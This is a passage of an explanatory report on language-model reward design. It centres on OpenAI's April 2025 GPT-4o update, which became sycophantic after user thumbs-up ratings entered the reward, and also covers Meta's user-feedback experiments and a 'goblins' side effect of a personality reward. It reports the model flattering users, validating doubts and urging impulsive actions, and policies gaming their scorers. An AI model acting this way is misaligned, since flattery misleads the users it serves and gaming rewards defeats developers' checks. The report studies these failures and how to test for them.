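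On the writing task, EvoRS averaged 802 seconds per training step, 57% longer than the fixed rubric. The agent accounted for only about 49 of those seconds because it ran once every five steps. Most of the extra time remained without the agent. OpenRS was slower still, at 1,037 seconds per step. A gain of nearly six points in roleplay may justify the extra time, but the gain in writing was less than one point.

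## GPT-4o in April 2025: a changed reward mix and a sycophantic model

EvoRS revises a reward every few training steps. Companies also revise rewards more slowly, by changing the mix of signals between versions of a product's model. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users.

### The update and the rollback

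OpenAI released the GPT-4o update over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Researchers call this sycophancy: telling users what they want to hear when they need correction or a second opinion. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives the example of a user who asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

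By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. To limit the damage, it changed the system prompt that night, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter explanation from the same week.

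### What changed in the reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations.

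OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its account does not describe that signal or give any weights. A new signal can weaken an old one even if nobody lowers the old one's weight. Suppose the primary scores for a group of answers have a standard deviation of 0.3. Under GRPO, an answer that scores 0.3 above the mean gets an advantage of 1. If developers add user ratings that are uncorrelated with the primary scores and have a standard deviation of 0.4, the total has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the same 0.3 contributes only 0.6 to the advantage. If the ratings also favour flattery, they can reverse the order of two answers, as changing the weights did for P and Q.

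OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment". Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company thought each may have contributed to the problem when combined. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, give a simpler explanation: staff found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account mentions a training run that removed only the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

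The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The extra reward introduced in April cannot explain the sycophancy that was already present in March.

The incident is therefore weak evidence about dynamic reward models in general. OpenAI's staff changed the sources and weights of the reward between versions. No reward model revised itself in response to the policy, as in a self-rewarding loop, and OpenAI does not say that the weights changed during training. The risk came from adding a source of reward without knowing what it would displace, and a developer who had chosen the same mix at the start and kept it fixed would have given the policy the same incentive to flatter.

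### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI had tested many of its adjustments separately and then evaluated the combined model. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for deployment tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it.

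The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had just added the thumbs ratings to the reward, and the other measures are closely related to them. A policy trained to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them whether or not its answers have improved, so a good result was weak evidence that the new reward was sound. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

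The remaining check was hands-on testing by staff, and accounts of it differ. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. According to three employees quoted by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By either account, OpenAI had a subjective warning but favourable numbers, and it launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

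The risk of sycophancy was already known. Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had reported that agreement with a user's views was one of the features that best predicted human preference judgments.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI announced several changes to how it approves a model:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
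- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Spot checks and interactive testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- It would test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

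OpenAI also said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI added a penalty for sycophancy to the reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy, using conversations that resembled real traffic, and trained the model on those scores. On an offline evaluation where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

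These are large improvements, though GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. Turning a test into a reward makes it less useful as a test, because the policy may learn to satisfy the scorer. The system card does not specify whether a different scorer measured the results. Reducing sycophancy still conflicted with winning users' approval. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

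### Later evidence on rewards from users

OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of user feedback, but an experiment at Meta nearly does. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's assistant would mark an answer with a heart, which users did for about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, changing only the weight on predicted hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

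| Weight on hearts | Helpfulness as a share of all the weights | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 64% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 54% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell even though its weight stayed the same, which is the kind of dilution OpenAI suspected. Safety scores also fell. The answers became more cheerful, and the policy with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every turn. People often leave a heart as they sign off, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The researchers did not measure sycophancy, so the experiment supports only part of OpenAI's explanation. The smaller rise in hearts is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 19%.

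Before this training, the heart model's average score closely tracked the rate of hearts in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them optimised for hearts. The model also correctly predicted the direction of change for the new policies. But hearts measure only a narrow part of quality, and Han and colleagues recommend using the model to approve releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

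Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's fictional chatbot characters, reached the stricter conclusion that models of user ratings are unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. They found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and they link this to the problem in ChatGPT. Users also skip the rating when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and rate the final answer up instead, so a model trained on their ratings scores long answers above useful questions. The team used these models only to help rank candidate answers for supervised training, where the policy has less opportunity to exploit them.

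Human judgments favour agreement in some settings but not others, however. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three public sets of human comparisons. They calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, as shares of all comparisons. The margin was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. On moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the margin was 23.4 points in the Arena votes and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Like ChatGPT's ratings, the Arena votes come from ordinary users, but each vote compares two answers, whereas a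 thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one. The researchers also did not train a model on any of these preferences.

The tests also gave some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Placing a short profile of the user directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7 points on average. The profiles were synthetic, and the effect was smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the question.

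### Testing what the old reward prevented

Developers who change a reward usually check that the new policy has improved in the way they wanted. The GPT-4o update also needed a regression test, which checks that something that used to work still does. That test should have checked whether the new reward still restrained flattery as the old one had.

Part of such a test can run before any training. Developers could collect prompts in which the user is wrong, write one answer to each that corrects the user and one that agrees, and score both with the old and new reward mixes. If the old mix preferred the correction in 90% of pairs and the new one in 70%, they would know that the change had weakened a restraint on sycophancy. They would need to write the agreeing answers deliberately, because a policy trained under the old reward seldom produces the behaviour it suppressed. Replaying the policy's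 recent answers, as EvoRS does, could therefore miss the problem. The set should also include prompts in which the user is right, so that a model can't pass by always disagreeing.

Like EvoRS's replays, such scores cannot show how far the policy will follow the incentive. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against judges whose rubrics either emphasised a value, such as supportiveness, or favoured its opposite. They had picked 20 values likely to make a judge reward agreement. Inappropriate agreement was 0.3 points higher under the emphasising rubrics after 10 steps and 3.0 points higher after 1,000. A developer therefore also needs to measure the trained policy, preferably at several checkpoints. When an update combines several changes, training a separate version without each one would show which change matters, though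 this requires more runs.

A regression test covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a side effect that nobody would have thought to test for. The company had added a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and its models began to mention goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit by comparing the reward's scores for answers to the same task with and without those words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward gave higher scores to the answers that contained them.

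The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. These mentions also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than the model before it, although it never had the Nerdy personality.
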